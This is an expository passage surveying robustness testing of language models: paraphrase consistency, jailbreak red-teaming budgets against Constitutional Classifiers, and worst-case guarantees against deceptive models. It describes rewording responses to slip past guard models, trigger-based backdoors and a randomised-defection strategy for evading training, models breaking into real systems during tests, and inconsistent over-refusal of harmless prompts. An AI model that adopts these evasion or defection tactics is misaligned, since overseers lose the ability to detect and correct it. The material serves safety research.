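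Translating a prompt should change the language of the answer but not its substance. If $t$ translates a text and $M(x)$ is the model's answer to prompt $x$, then, roughly, $M(t(x))$ should mean the same as $t(M(x))$. Testing this requires a second judge to compare the answers across languages. Sometimes the substance should change too, because a user's language can be evidence about where they live. Someone who asks in French which number to call in an emergency may need a different number from someone who asks in English.

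Added context should change a model's answer only if it is relevant. A patient's remark about the weather should not affect advice about medicines, but the remark that she is pregnant must rule out thalidomide. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) tests both relevant and irrelevant edits, measuring how far each moves probability estimates derived from a language model. Paraphrases kept the estimates within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases in one set of tests and in all cases in the other. Irrelevant text had a modest effect, and contradictory evidence moved the estimates, as it should. Reordering the same information sometimes moved them too, which it should not. The experiment had only 24 scenarios, but its design is better than a test of paraphrases alone, which a model can pass by ignoring its input.

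A changed purpose is the hardest case, because the model usually cannot check it. If a user asks how to open a certain kind of lock and adds that the house belongs to a neighbour who is on holiday, the model may rightly refuse. A harmless purpose deserves less weight, since anybody can claim one. It can justify a fuller answer to a low-risk question, but instructions for a nerve agent stay unacceptable even if the user says they are for a novel. The requirement should therefore allow a stated purpose to make the model more cautious, but not to justify an output that is unacceptable for everyone.

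### When there is no original to stay close to

The nerve agent example shows where this approach fails. A norm ball and $S(x)$ both limit the attacker to edits of an original input, but as Rando and colleagues argue, a jailbreak has no such original, because its output is unacceptable whatever the input was.

A developer could try to restore a bound by listing harmful requests $x_1, \dots, x_m$ and requiring a refusal throughout each $S(x_i)$. The guarantee then covers

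$$S(x_1) \cup S(x_2) \cup \dots \cup S(x_m),$$

which is only as complete as the list. An attacker can ask for something that nobody listed. They can also split a request into questions that each look harmless, none of which means the same as the original. Making the sets around the listed requests larger does not reliably help, because the split questions may be close to requests that the model ought to answer.

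Rando and colleagues argue that without a bound on the set, developers cannot search all of it for its worst member, and a formal defence has no defined region to protect. Researchers also lose a common standard for comparing attacks, since one may use a role-play story, another a string of gibberish and a third a very long prompt, while some attackers even retrain the model.

Even without a closeness requirement, someone still has to decide whether to count a prompt that supplies the harmful text and asks the model to repeat it. They can exclude such prompts or write a failure condition that compares the output with what the attacker already had.

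Some researchers reply that language models make the problem easier. A classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give pictures of cats that label, whereas a chat assistant only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same dangerous knowledge can appear in many forms, including pieces that are harmless separately. This makes the failure condition hard to define, but it does not justify using closeness to bound the uncertainty set. Paraphrases of known harmful requests are still useful tests because any failure on them is real, though success on them is little evidence of how a model will handle the prompts that an attacker will invent.

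### Consistent treatment of harmless requests

Consistency across paraphrases matters more when no particular output is forbidden. If a model answers a harmless question in one wording and refuses it in another, both responses may be safe, but whether the user gets an answer depends on the wording. An overall refusal rate does not detect this. Suppose a model refuses 4.65% of prompts, which come in groups of six paraphrases. About a quarter of the groups will receive both answers and refusals if the model decides independently for each prompt, but none will if it decides once for each group.

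Anonto and colleagues tried to measure the difference with about 10,000 harmless prompts, built from 2,000 originals. For each prompt a model refused, they found the five most similar prompts that it had accepted. They combined differences in word embeddings and in the model's predictions into a "confusion" score. Mistral 7B refused 4.65% of the prompts and Qwen 3 8B refused 4.66%, but 40.88% of Mistral's refusals had a score of at least 0.75, compared with 0.40% of Qwen's.

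That hundredfold gap exaggerates the difference. The average scores were 0.737 and 0.670, and the threshold of 0.75 happens to be just above the higher one, Mistral's. The nearest accepted prompts also may not be paraphrases of the refused one, and the score rises as the two prompts' wording differs more. A simpler measure would be the share of paraphrase groups in which some prompts are accepted and others refused.

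Results on other behaviour vary with the task:

- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested questions about priorities, such as which problem to deal with first. A model reworded 285 prompts, and 262 of the new versions passed two judges. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in the choices of four models.
- *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) examined whether models give in when a user pushes back. Across three phrasings of each case, all four models were only moderately consistent.
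- *RoParQ* (2025) found that larger models usually answer paraphrased questions more consistently, though gaps remain. Training on paraphrases brought small models up to the level of much larger ones.

These tests mostly measure typical paraphrases, so a model may pass one and still have a bad worst case within $S(x)$. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) notes that researchers usually select paraphrases for similarity and variety, and rarely look for the wordings most likely to expose a weakness. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* states that its result does not extend to arbitrary rewording.

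### Consistency that comes from ignoring the content

Consistency also matters for guard models, which check whether another model's response is safe. Pinneri and Louizos tested six of them by rewording responses. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of the responses a guard had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. Rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the unsafe groups were very small, but the result is still worrying because rewording a harmful response may get it past the guard.

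An example from Pinneri and Louizos again shows the problem with judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. A guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. They treat the two refusals as equivalent, although only the second implies that the request was unsafe. Both are harmless, so the low score is a mistake whether or not they are equivalent, and an absolute failure condition identifies it without comparing their meanings.

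They then trained the guards to give every paraphrase in a group the same score. Using the group's average score as the target reduced verdict changes the most, but largely by pushing all scores towards "safe". Some guards no longer confidently called any response unsafe, and accuracy on a separate safety test fell by about 1%. Koomullil describes the extreme case, a program that gives every text the same embedding and so is perfectly stable under paraphrase but useless.

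Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on how the scores are spread. If a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, the target is the score a quarter of the way up the group, which keeps it near the less safe majority. If a few look much less safe, the target is the score three quarters of the way up. This reduced the average rate of changed verdicts by 45–81%, and accuracy improved for five of the six guards. The gains were less consistent in unfamiliar styles, such as legal language or pirate talk. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the rate fell from 58% to 37% among responses first judged unsafe, but rose from 6% to 10% among those first judged safe.

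### What certificates for meaning cover

A certificate would replace tests on sampled paraphrases with a proof for the whole set. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *CluCERT*, adapt randomized smoothing to text:

1. Pick a random subset of the words to keep, and replace the others with similar words.
2. Repeat this many times, and discard copies whose meaning seems to have drifted.
3. Classify the remaining copies, and take the most common answer.
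4. From the size of the majority, calculate how many words an attacker could change without changing that answer.

Suppose a sentence has 20 words and each copy keeps four of them. If an attacker changes one word, 20% of copies contain it. If the attacker changes two words, 37% of copies contain at least one of them, and with three, 51% do. If all the original copies got the same answer, at least 63% still get it after two changes, but a majority may not after three, so the certificate covers up to two changed words.

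The average certificate covered changes to 1.16 words in mathematical problems, 1.58 in film reviews and 3.51 in news articles. Because the certified set is defined by the number of changed words, it differs from $S(x)$. It leaves out a paraphrase that restructures the sentence, and it includes replacing "good" with "bad" in a review, which should change the answer.

The proof also wrongly assumes that a changed word affects a copy only if the copy keeps that word. A synonym depends on the word it replaces, so the change can affect the copy even when the copy replaces that word.

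A certificate can prove less than its name suggests. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) presents "Certified Semantic Smoothing", which also limits the number of changed tokens and assumes that the attacker leaves the prompt's structural tokens alone. Wrapping a request in a role-play story can easily exceed that limit. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) offers a certificate against random changes to a prompt, which suits accidental variation but not an attacker who picks the worst wording.

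Some image certificates cover transformations specified in advance, such as rotations. Their sets are easy to understand but leave out every other natural change. In *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*, Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) instead estimate natural changes from data. They find the 500 photographs most similar to a given one, work out how these vary, and add more noise in the directions with more variation. The certified set is an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction in which the similar photographs vary most.

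One test used 100 photographs of faces, and the task was to tell whether the person was smiling. With the noise setting at 0.5, the method certified the correct answer for 92% of the photographs, compared with 45% for ordinary smoothing. However, the same setting means different amounts of noise in the two methods, so the two percentages are for guarantees of different sizes.

The estimated set has its own weaknesses. The 500 neighbours define at most 499 directions, far fewer than the number of values in a photograph, so almost any change to a single pixel, however small, falls outside the set. If the neighbours include both smiling and unsmiling faces, the ellipsoid can extend towards pictures with a different correct answer. Finally, the proof keeps the noise fixed at the pattern estimated for the original photograph. A system that receives only the edited photograph would find different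 neighbours and use different noise, so the certificate does not guarantee its answer.

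## What an attacker with a limited budget can produce

A jailbreak has no original input to stay close to, but the attacker's resources can still bound the uncertainty set, because the attacker has to find a harmful input before using it.

### A set defined by a search

Let $M$ be the model, $K$ what the attacker knows at the start and $B$ the attacker budget. The uncertainty set is

$$U_{B,K}(M) = \{x : \text{some procedure that starts from } K \text{ and costs at most } B \text{ finds } x \text{ against } M\}.$$

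The definition would be useless without $K$, because every input would belong to the set. For any input, there is a trivial procedure that types it out using almost none of the budget. An attacker needs the budget to work out which input to type. The definition must also specify the probability with which a procedure "finds" a failure, because a program that types at random has a tiny chance of producing any given text. A usable requirement is that no procedure within the budget finds a failure with a probability above, say, 1%.

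Cryptographers define security in a similar way. Their formal definitions usually cover all attackers who stay within some limit on computation, as Nasr and colleagues note. But cryptographers can relate the computation an attack needs to the difficulty of mathematical problems that people have studied for decades. Nobody has a comparable argument for a language model, so developers estimate the effort an attack takes by paying people to attack the model.

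The attacker's budget $B$ limits the search, whereas $\Gamma$ in the feed mill example's budgeted set limited how far the data could move. A search with a small $B$ may still end very far from any ordinary input.

$U_{B,K}(M)$ changes whenever the developer changes the model, unlike a norm ball around a photograph, which is the same for every classifier. Retraining on a known failure may remove it, but the attacker can then search the new model for others.

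The set also depends on what the attacker can see. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's parameters, those who see only the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the final text. The first group includes anyone who attacks an open-weight model, whose parameters are public. Davies (2025) found in *State of Jailbreaks* that such models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

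Finally, an attack's success depends on whether the attacker can adapt after seeing the defence. Nasr and colleagues allowed this and defeated most of the published defences they tested.

### What the same money buys a year later

If an attack consists mainly of running AI models, it gets cheaper as the models get cheaper to run. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $1 million of model use today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline, between five- and tenfold a year.

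Suppose a defence multiplies the cost of an attack by $m$, and prices fall by a factor of $r$ each year. The attack is back at its old price after

$$\frac{\ln m}{\ln r} \text{ years.}$$

With $r = 13$, a defence that doubles the cost gains about three months, and one that raises it 40-fold gains about 17 months. With $r = 5$, the gains are about five months and 27 months.

These rates are for benchmark scores, and the cost of attacks may fall at different rates. The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later, so attacks that depend on the newest models should get cheaper fastest. The cost of human work does not fall until models can do that work, which is starting to happen. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated technique that produces jailbreaks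 for the best-defended systems.

Nasr and colleagues warn against calling a defence secure because breaking it takes a small amount of computation. A defence that a cluster of graphics chips can beat in 24 hours is much less secure than a cipher that no existing technology can break. They give their attackers large amounts of computation to test whether a defence works at all, and leave it to later research to estimate how much is needed to break it. That is sensible for judging a new idea, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs that estimate and needs to know how soon it will be out of date.

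### Minutes of human work

In their study of fictional injuries, Ziegler and colleagues made an early measurement of attackers' effort in human time. Their contractors could write any story text, so only their time limited the search. The table gives the average minutes a contractor needed to find an injury that the classifier missed, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
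|---|---|---|
| Without the word-substitution tool | 20 (16–24) | 44 (31–67) |
| With the tool | 13 (12–14) | 26 (24–29) |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time in both rows. But the attackers' equipment also improved during the project, which offset most of that gain. Contractors without the tool needed 20 minutes to beat the original classifier, and contractors with the tool needed 26 minutes to beat the final one.

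Measuring time also leaves out part of the improvement, since the failures that remained after training were less severe and more often only implied an injury. The final classifier rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, but on this task readers rated the filtered stories almost as highly as unfiltered ones, because the system could write another sentence when one was rejected.

Half an hour of a contractor's time would not deter an attacker, and the classifier was a small model from 2022. The experiment is still a useful precedent because measuring the effort per failure revealed an improvement that did not show up in tests on ordinary text.

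### Fluent text and computation

A developer can also try to shrink the uncertainty set by blocking inputs that do not look like ordinary language. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) combined such a filter with a count of the arithmetic operations an attacker uses, which allows attacks run on different hardware to be compared.

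Their filter uses a table of how often each token follows another in a large collection of books, web pages, code and other text. For a window of eight tokens $w_1, \dots, w_8$, it calculates the perplexity, a measure of how unusual the seven neighbouring pairs are:

$$\Big(\prod_{n=2}^{8} \frac{1}{P(w_n \mid w_{n-1})}\Big)^{1/7}.$$

The filter blocks a prompt if any window scores 38,276 or more, a threshold that lets 99.9% of ordinary text through. This is permissive, since the tokenizer has 32,000 tokens and a window where every token was equally likely to come next would score 32,000 and pass. A stricter filter would block more ordinary prompts, because they contain code, rare names and typing errors.

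Boreiko and colleagues tested five families of automated attack on ten small open models, with a filter that requires text to look roughly normal. The filter stopped two of the families almost completely in their original form. After the researchers adapted these two to the filter, their average success rates fell only from 28% to 24% and from 89% to 82%. The other three families, which were designed to produce fluent text, lost at most three percentage points, but their success rates without the filter were at most 22%. Such a filter therefore removes very little from the set of inputs an attacker can find.

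The researchers considered a filter that uses a language model to calculate perplexity. They preferred a simple table, partly because the model would have to evaluate every candidate the attacker tries. They feared that this extra computation would hide weaknesses without removing them. It would help deter attackers, at least until computation gets cheaper, but it would also hinder honest testers, who usually have less money than the most dangerous attackers.

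### Expert hours against Constitutional Classifiers

The largest published tests measure the budget in hours of skilled work. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence that Anthropic developed against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted and restricted kinds of content. A language model generates training examples from the list, and separate classifiers learn from them to block dangerous questions and answers.

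The failure condition was a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly all questions in a field. Making a weapon takes many steps, and a novice who gets one good answer still lacks the rest. Someone with a 60% chance of getting each of ten necessary answers would get all ten only 0.6% of the time, if the steps are independent and the person has no other source of information. These assumptions probably overstate the protection.

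Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. They tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if an automated grader found at least half as much relevant detail in it as in an unguarded model's answer. In an estimated 4,720 hours of work (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), no report met that standard on all ten questions, but nine met it on more than six.

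The company paid $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour. A determined attacker might spend far more. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that participants also had no reason to continue once they had reached half the detail.

The prototype's protection led it to refuse about 44% of ordinary traffic. The often-quoted increases of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation belong to a later version, which covered only chemical weapons. That version blocked over 95% of the automated attacks in a test, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the human participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype and never attacked the later version.

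*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing protection and cost together. Participants attacked four systems, this time trying to get answers to eight questions. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it got the system to answer more than five of them with half the detail of an unguarded model.

| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Refusals of real traffic | Added computation, relative to the first system |
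|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe first, classifier if needed | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The probe in the last system applies a simple formula to activations that the guarded model has already calculated, so it adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic on to a classifier. The reduction in computation is large and clear, and a refusal rate of one query in 2,000 is hard to object to.

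The evidence that the last system is also the most robust is weaker. It had 5 flaws per million attempts, compared with 19 for the first system, but that rate is based on a single flaw. If both systems were equally easy to break, their 14 flaws would split at least this favourably to the newer one by chance about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, and a result that good would happen by chance only about 4.5% of the time. Even this comparison is rough, because the questions and the rewards changed between tests.

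Cunningham and colleagues also show how much the choice of attackers matters. No participant found a universal jailbreak for the third system, but experts outside the programme, who had a larger budget and different knowledge, found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

The system in the first row of the table has the same general design as the prototype that survived thousands of hours, but its refusal rate is one that users would accept. Participants found four universal jailbreaks for it, after a self-reported average of 27 hours each. The much lower refusal rate probably explains part of the difference, though the guarded model and the classifiers had also changed.

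Bypassing a model's safeguards can take time and can also make its answers worse. Two attacks that got past the older classifiers lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's models, on a hard science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. A jailbreak that degrades the model this much may be of little use to a novice, who cannot tell which answers are wrong. But the large difference between the two attacks suggests that an attacker who keeps looking may find one that does less damage.

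### Turning a test into an estimate

In the test of the last system in the table, the participant who found the only flaw needed 30 hours, while all participants together spent an estimated 1,736 hours. The first figure is more relevant to an organisation that already employs an excellent attacker, and the second to one that has to recruit people without knowing who is good.

A test that finds no universal jailbreak also gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. If every hour of work has the same chance of success and the average time needed is $m$ hours, the chance of finding nothing in $H$ hours is $e^{-H/m}$. This chance is below 5% if $m$ is less than about $H/3$, so finding nothing supports the claim that $m$ is at least about $H/3$. For the 1,736 hours, the limit is about 580 hours.

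That limit is lower than the headline figure suggests, and it depends on the assumption that everyone's hours are equally productive, which is doubtful when a few people find most of the flaws. An expert who was too busy to join the test might find in a week what the participants would not have found in a year.

### Times to defeat deployed safeguards

AISI's experts regularly attack the leading companies' systems and report how long they need to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads this work, said in December 2025 that the time for some models had risen from ten minutes to seven hours within six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold. The team still beat every system it tested. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the team had obtained hacking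 advice from the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours.

These times depend heavily on the subject. Davies puts the time at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Capability scores explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance, so more capable models are not automatically better protected. Davies attributes the gains in resistance to the companies' engineering work. If he is right, a company can choose which subjects take longer to attack, and a single time for a whole model means little.

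Seven hours is long for a curious user but very short for a criminal group. A practised team took that long, so most people would need longer. The six-hour result for hacking advice does not show that protection got worse after December, because the model and the subject were different.

The time needed to defeat a safeguard also depends on what counts as failure. In June 2026, a researcher said he had beaten the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newly released model. According to the journalist Eduard Kovacs, the company replied that some outputs came from elsewhere and the others contained only general information from public sources. The safeguards had therefore failed within days under a strict condition but held under the company's. Anthropic has since published a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which could make such disputes easier to settle if other companies adopt it.

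### Deterrence and shared attacks

The best argument for attacker budgets is that security usually works by making attacks unprofitable. A safe is good enough if opening it costs more than the contents are worth. If a successful attack is worth $v$ to someone and finding it costs $c$, they have a reason to try only when $v > c$. A developer who raises $c$ deters everyone with a smaller $v$, even if failures still exist.

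Budgets can also be measured, in hours and dollars. These units provide a common standard for comparing jailbreaks of any form, which Rando and colleagues found was missing.

However, the simple calculation treats each attacker separately, and attackers can share. Davies compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe for getting harmful information out of a model again and again. If $n$ people can use the recipe and each gains $v$, the group has a reason to search whenever

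$$nv > c.$$

If 10,000 people each spend ten minutes on an attack, they spend 1,667 hours in total, nearly as many as the participants spent on the last system in the table. Once one of them publishes a working input, the rest can copy it. The right budget to assume for a widely used model is therefore the combined budget of everyone who might look for a failure and share it, which is much harder to estimate than one person's.

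Deterrence also fails against people who value success highly enough. The 4,720 hours spent on the first prototype are two to three years of full-time work for one person, which a state weapons programme could easily supply. A budget also doesn't account for failures that occur without an attacker.

The other weakness is that a fruitless test shows only that one team failed. For example, experts beat the third system after the paid participants had failed to. A developer can reduce this weakness by using several independent teams and giving them more information than real attackers would have, as Anthropic did when it told participants how the prototype worked. But the claim is still an estimate about human ingenuity, and it should come with a date, a description of the testers and the failure condition they used.

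### Patching as an adjustable decision

A company that runs its own model can change the safeguards after it discovers an attack. The change is an adjustable decision, like the second dose in the radiotherapy example, and the attack is the new observation. A good patch removes the known input and related ones from $U_{B,K}(M)$, so attackers have to run another search.

How much this helps depends on speed. Suppose people discover new attacks at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per month, and the company needs $\tau$ months to notice and fix each one. The share of the time in which at least one attack works is

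$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}.$$

With one new attack a month and three days for each repair, the exposure is about 10%. If each repair takes a month, it is 63%. Halving the repair time reduces the exposure as much as doubling the cost of finding an attack, if the number of discoveries is inversely proportional to that cost.

Finding flaws before release is better still. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both institutes tested several versions of the company's classifiers before it released the models. AISI reports finding dozens of vulnerabilities in joint tests with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks.

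When thousands of people copy an attack from a public forum, the developer soon learns of it too and can patch it. Patching therefore works best against these people, who are also the easiest to deter, and less well against a careful attacker who keeps an attack secret and may be able to use it for months.

Like other decisions that can be adjusted later, relying on patches fails if the first successful attack does irreparable harm. If a jailbreak produced working instructions for a nerve agent, a patch would not stop anyone who had already saved them. With an open-weight model, the developer cannot even prevent the jailbreak from being used again, because people can keep running the copies they have downloaded.

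## Guarantees over all inputs

The largest candidate set contains every input the system could receive. It therefore includes inputs that cause failures without an attacker, which an attacker budget does not limit, and nobody has to predict what users, attackers or the surroundings will produce. The difficulty is then in choosing a failure condition that a system can avoid on every input, and in getting evidence that it does.

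### The case for leaving nothing out

Paul Christiano's 2018 argument for worst-case guarantees has three premises, which do not all support an uncertainty set of the same size.

He starts from a high-stakes setting, in which a powerful system could quickly do irreversible damage. This premise affects only how strong the guarantee must be, and the guarantee could still cover a fairly small set of inputs.

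Deployment will also bring inputs that training did not. This is a reason to include every plausible situation in the uncertainty set, even ones nobody has thought of, but not a string of a million random characters, which no user will ever send.

Finally, a misaligned model may behave badly only when it detects particular circumstances. A tester who excludes an input as too strange may therefore exclude one that triggers the bad behaviour. Adversarial training on a smaller set can even help to hide the problem, because it removes bad behaviour where the adversary can find it and may leave the rest. This possibility is the main reason to include every input. It fits the general principle in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* that people facing a system that is optimising against them should look for designs they can strongly argue are infallible. The strength of this reason depends on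 how likely training is to produce such a model.

### Dangerous inputs without an attacker

Recent evidence supports the premise about new inputs. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

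These inputs combined a legitimate task, a false statement about the setting, and a live connection. Nobody designed them to cause harm. Testing small changes to the wording would not have revealed the danger, because it came from the combination.

Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment, so these cases are much better evidence for the premise about new inputs than for the premise about models that wait for a signal.

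Other AI systems could also supply the dangerous input. For example, one agent in a team might cheat on a task and get away with it, and its teammates might see this and copy it. Testing one agent at a time would miss such inputs, because they exist only once another agent has cheated. The failures also would not be independent, since each one could cause the next.

### Malign and benign failures

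No system can give the right answer to every possible input, so a guarantee over all inputs needs a narrow definition of failure. Christiano proposes keeping every input in the set but ruling out only malign failures, in which a system still acts competently but toward an unintended goal. In a benign failure, the system can't handle a situation and performs badly. Christiano thinks eliminating benign failures in the worst case is neither necessary nor possible.

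"Benign" describes the cause of a failure, not the damage it does. Christiano counts failures that serve an outside attacker as benign, so a jailbreak that produces instructions for a nerve agent is normally benign. A guarantee against malign failures would leave misuse entirely to other protections.

He gives a reason to expect malign failures to be easier to find. Pursuing an unintended goal competently takes intelligence, and training makes a part of the model intelligent only by exercising it. So the parts a malign failure would use must already be active on training inputs, even if they do nothing harmful there. Developers who can interpret the model's internal computations might recognise these parts without seeing the input that triggers the failure.

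The alignment researcher Rohin Shah initially took this argument to assume that models do not generalise beyond their training data. Christiano replied that it assumes only that every intelligent part of the model has had some role in training. The argument is plausible but may not help much in practice, because a model that plans well uses the same planning ability for good and bad goals. Seeing that ability at work on training data therefore does not reveal what the model would use it for on other inputs.

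The two kinds of failure are also less distinct than their definitions imply. Christiano himself describes a system that predicts a person's preferences and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is even slightly wrong, the search can find a strategy that satisfies the prediction but harms the person. The failure starts as incompetence but results in a capable system working against the person's interests.

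The break-ins during Anthropic's tests are also hard to classify. The models acted competently and pursued the tasks their testers had set. The failure was benign if they sincerely took the outside systems for part of the exercise, but malign if they gave evidence to the contrary too little weight because finishing the task mattered more to them than possible harm to outsiders. Either cause can produce the same break-in, so a failure condition defined only on the input and output cannot distinguish them. A guarantee against malign failures would have to refer to the model's internal computations, which are harder to specify and check.

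Christiano hoped that requiring corrigibility would draw a clearer line between acceptable and unacceptable behavior. A corrigible system is, roughly, one that keeps people informed and accepts their corrections. A model can be corrigible without knowing exactly what people want, so a small error about their preferences would not necessarily make it act against them. He called this hope highly speculative.

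Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, uses a related condition in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). Following Christiano, he calls behaviour acceptable according to a standard that has to satisfy two requirements:

- If a model always behaves acceptably and also does well on average, people can be happy with it.
- Requiring acceptable behaviour everywhere does not make a hard problem much harder.

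This standard allows honest mistakes. Forbidding more makes people safer but makes the standard harder to meet. For example, "Never recommend thalidomide to a pregnant patient" is easy to satisfy but covers very little, while "Never do anything that a well-informed patient would regret" covers nearly everything but is impossible for any doctor to meet.

### A trigger that nobody can produce

Even with a clear failure condition, the adversary may be unable to produce the input that causes the failure. Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits that is the product of two primes. Finding the two primes is extremely hard, but anybody can check a proposed answer by multiplying. Imagine a model that works as follows:

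1. It looks for two whole numbers greater than 1 in its input whose product is RSA-2048.
2. If it finds them, it behaves badly.
3. Otherwise, it behaves well.

An adversary could understand this model perfectly and still find no input on which it fails, because finding one would require factoring the number, so adversarial training would never penalise the model. But if someone later published the factors, the model could read them and begin to misbehave.

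The premise of this extreme example may not hold for much longer. Stephen Weis reports in *RSA-896* that he factored a smaller challenge number with Claude on 19 September 2026. On 1 December, the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) still listed RSA-2048 as unfactored, and estimated that the best public method would need about 35 billion times as much work for it as for RSA-896. Four days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had already advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

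If the discovery makes RSA-2048 practical to factor, developers who know the method could produce the trigger during training, but others could not, because the companies are withholding their methods. A model could also depend on a different puzzle. Anthropic and OpenAI say their findings do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics.

In a real model, the condition would hardly need to involve cryptography. Hubinger generalises the example to every condition that is easier to check than to bring about. One of his cases is the date. A tester can type next year's date into a prompt, but can't write next year's news in convincing detail. Testers may not even know whether any input meets the condition. The condition could be a text that SHA-512, a standard scrambling function, turns into a string of zeros. Such a text very probably exists, but nobody has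 proved it.

A deceptive model can also do without a trigger. Suppose it misbehaves at random with the same small probability at every step, and developers discard it if it does so once in $m$ training steps. If the model's only aim is to misbehave at least once during the $n$ steps of deployment, it should choose the probability $p$ of behaving well at each step so as to maximise

$$p^m(1 - p^n).$$

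The maximum is at $p^n = m/(m+n)$. If a model survives training, it misbehaves during deployment with probability $n/(m+n)$, which is 50% if the two periods are equally long and 99% if deployment is 99 times longer. A search for especially bad inputs would find none, because every input is equally dangerous.

### Describing an input without constructing it

Christiano addresses the RSA-2048 problem by making the adversary's job easier. In relaxed adversarial training, the adversary may submit a pseudo-input, a description of a possible input. "An input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" is a valid pseudo-input, although nobody can write out an input that fits it. The overseers, who may be people with AI assistance, then judge whether the model would behave unacceptably on such an input. If so, training penalises the model.

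Christiano sets two requirements for a set of pseudo-inputs. It must remain easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model would behave unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find one easily. The first requirement rules out descriptions such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", which no model could pass because the description already includes the failure being tested for.

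Hubinger replaces this exclusion with a calculation. Let $x$ stand for everything the model receives during deployment, and let $C$ equal 1 if it behaves unacceptably at any point. A pseudo-input is a condition $\alpha$ that $x$ may or may not meet. For any such condition,

$$\mathbb{P}[C = 1] \;\ge\; \mathbb{P}[x \text{ meets } \alpha]\cdot \mathbb{P}[C = 1 \mid x \text{ meets } \alpha].$$

The adversary looks for the condition with the largest product on the right, and the model's penalty is the overseers' estimate of that product. Suppose the overseers think there is a 1% chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear during deployment, and are certain that the model would misbehave if they did. The penalty is then 0.01. An ordinary adversary has to construct the input, which it can't do without the factors, so the penalty would be zero.

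This version doesn't require banning the unfair description. If no possible input would make the model want to kill everyone, the probability of meeting that description is zero, and so is the penalty. But the guarantee now depends on a forecast of deployment. If the overseers wrongly consider a circumstance impossible, it gets no penalty, which brings back some of the weakness that including every input was supposed to remove.

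The second factor is harder to estimate because the overseers cannot run the model on an input they do not have, so they must infer its behaviour from its internal computations. If the model records the result of its check in one place, they could change that record to "found" and observe how the model behaves. Latent adversarial training, which alters a model's activations, is a practical step towards this. But a model could scramble the check and spread it across many computations, and telling whether two circuits compute the same function is computationally hard in general.

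Hubinger's design is also circular, because the adversary and the overseer are both amplified versions of the model, meaning the model with extra help such as human supervision and more computation. They should therefore know about any condition the model can recognise. But if the model is deceptive, its amplified version may be deceptive too, and may report that all is well. Hubinger suggests keeping people involved and using an older version that the developers still trust. If that version finds a problem, the developers can search back through the training history for the point where it began and retrain from just before it. This works only if every dangerous change is detected before the model becomes able to deceive its overseer, and the proposal includes no test to establish that.

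### Why a larger set can be easier to search

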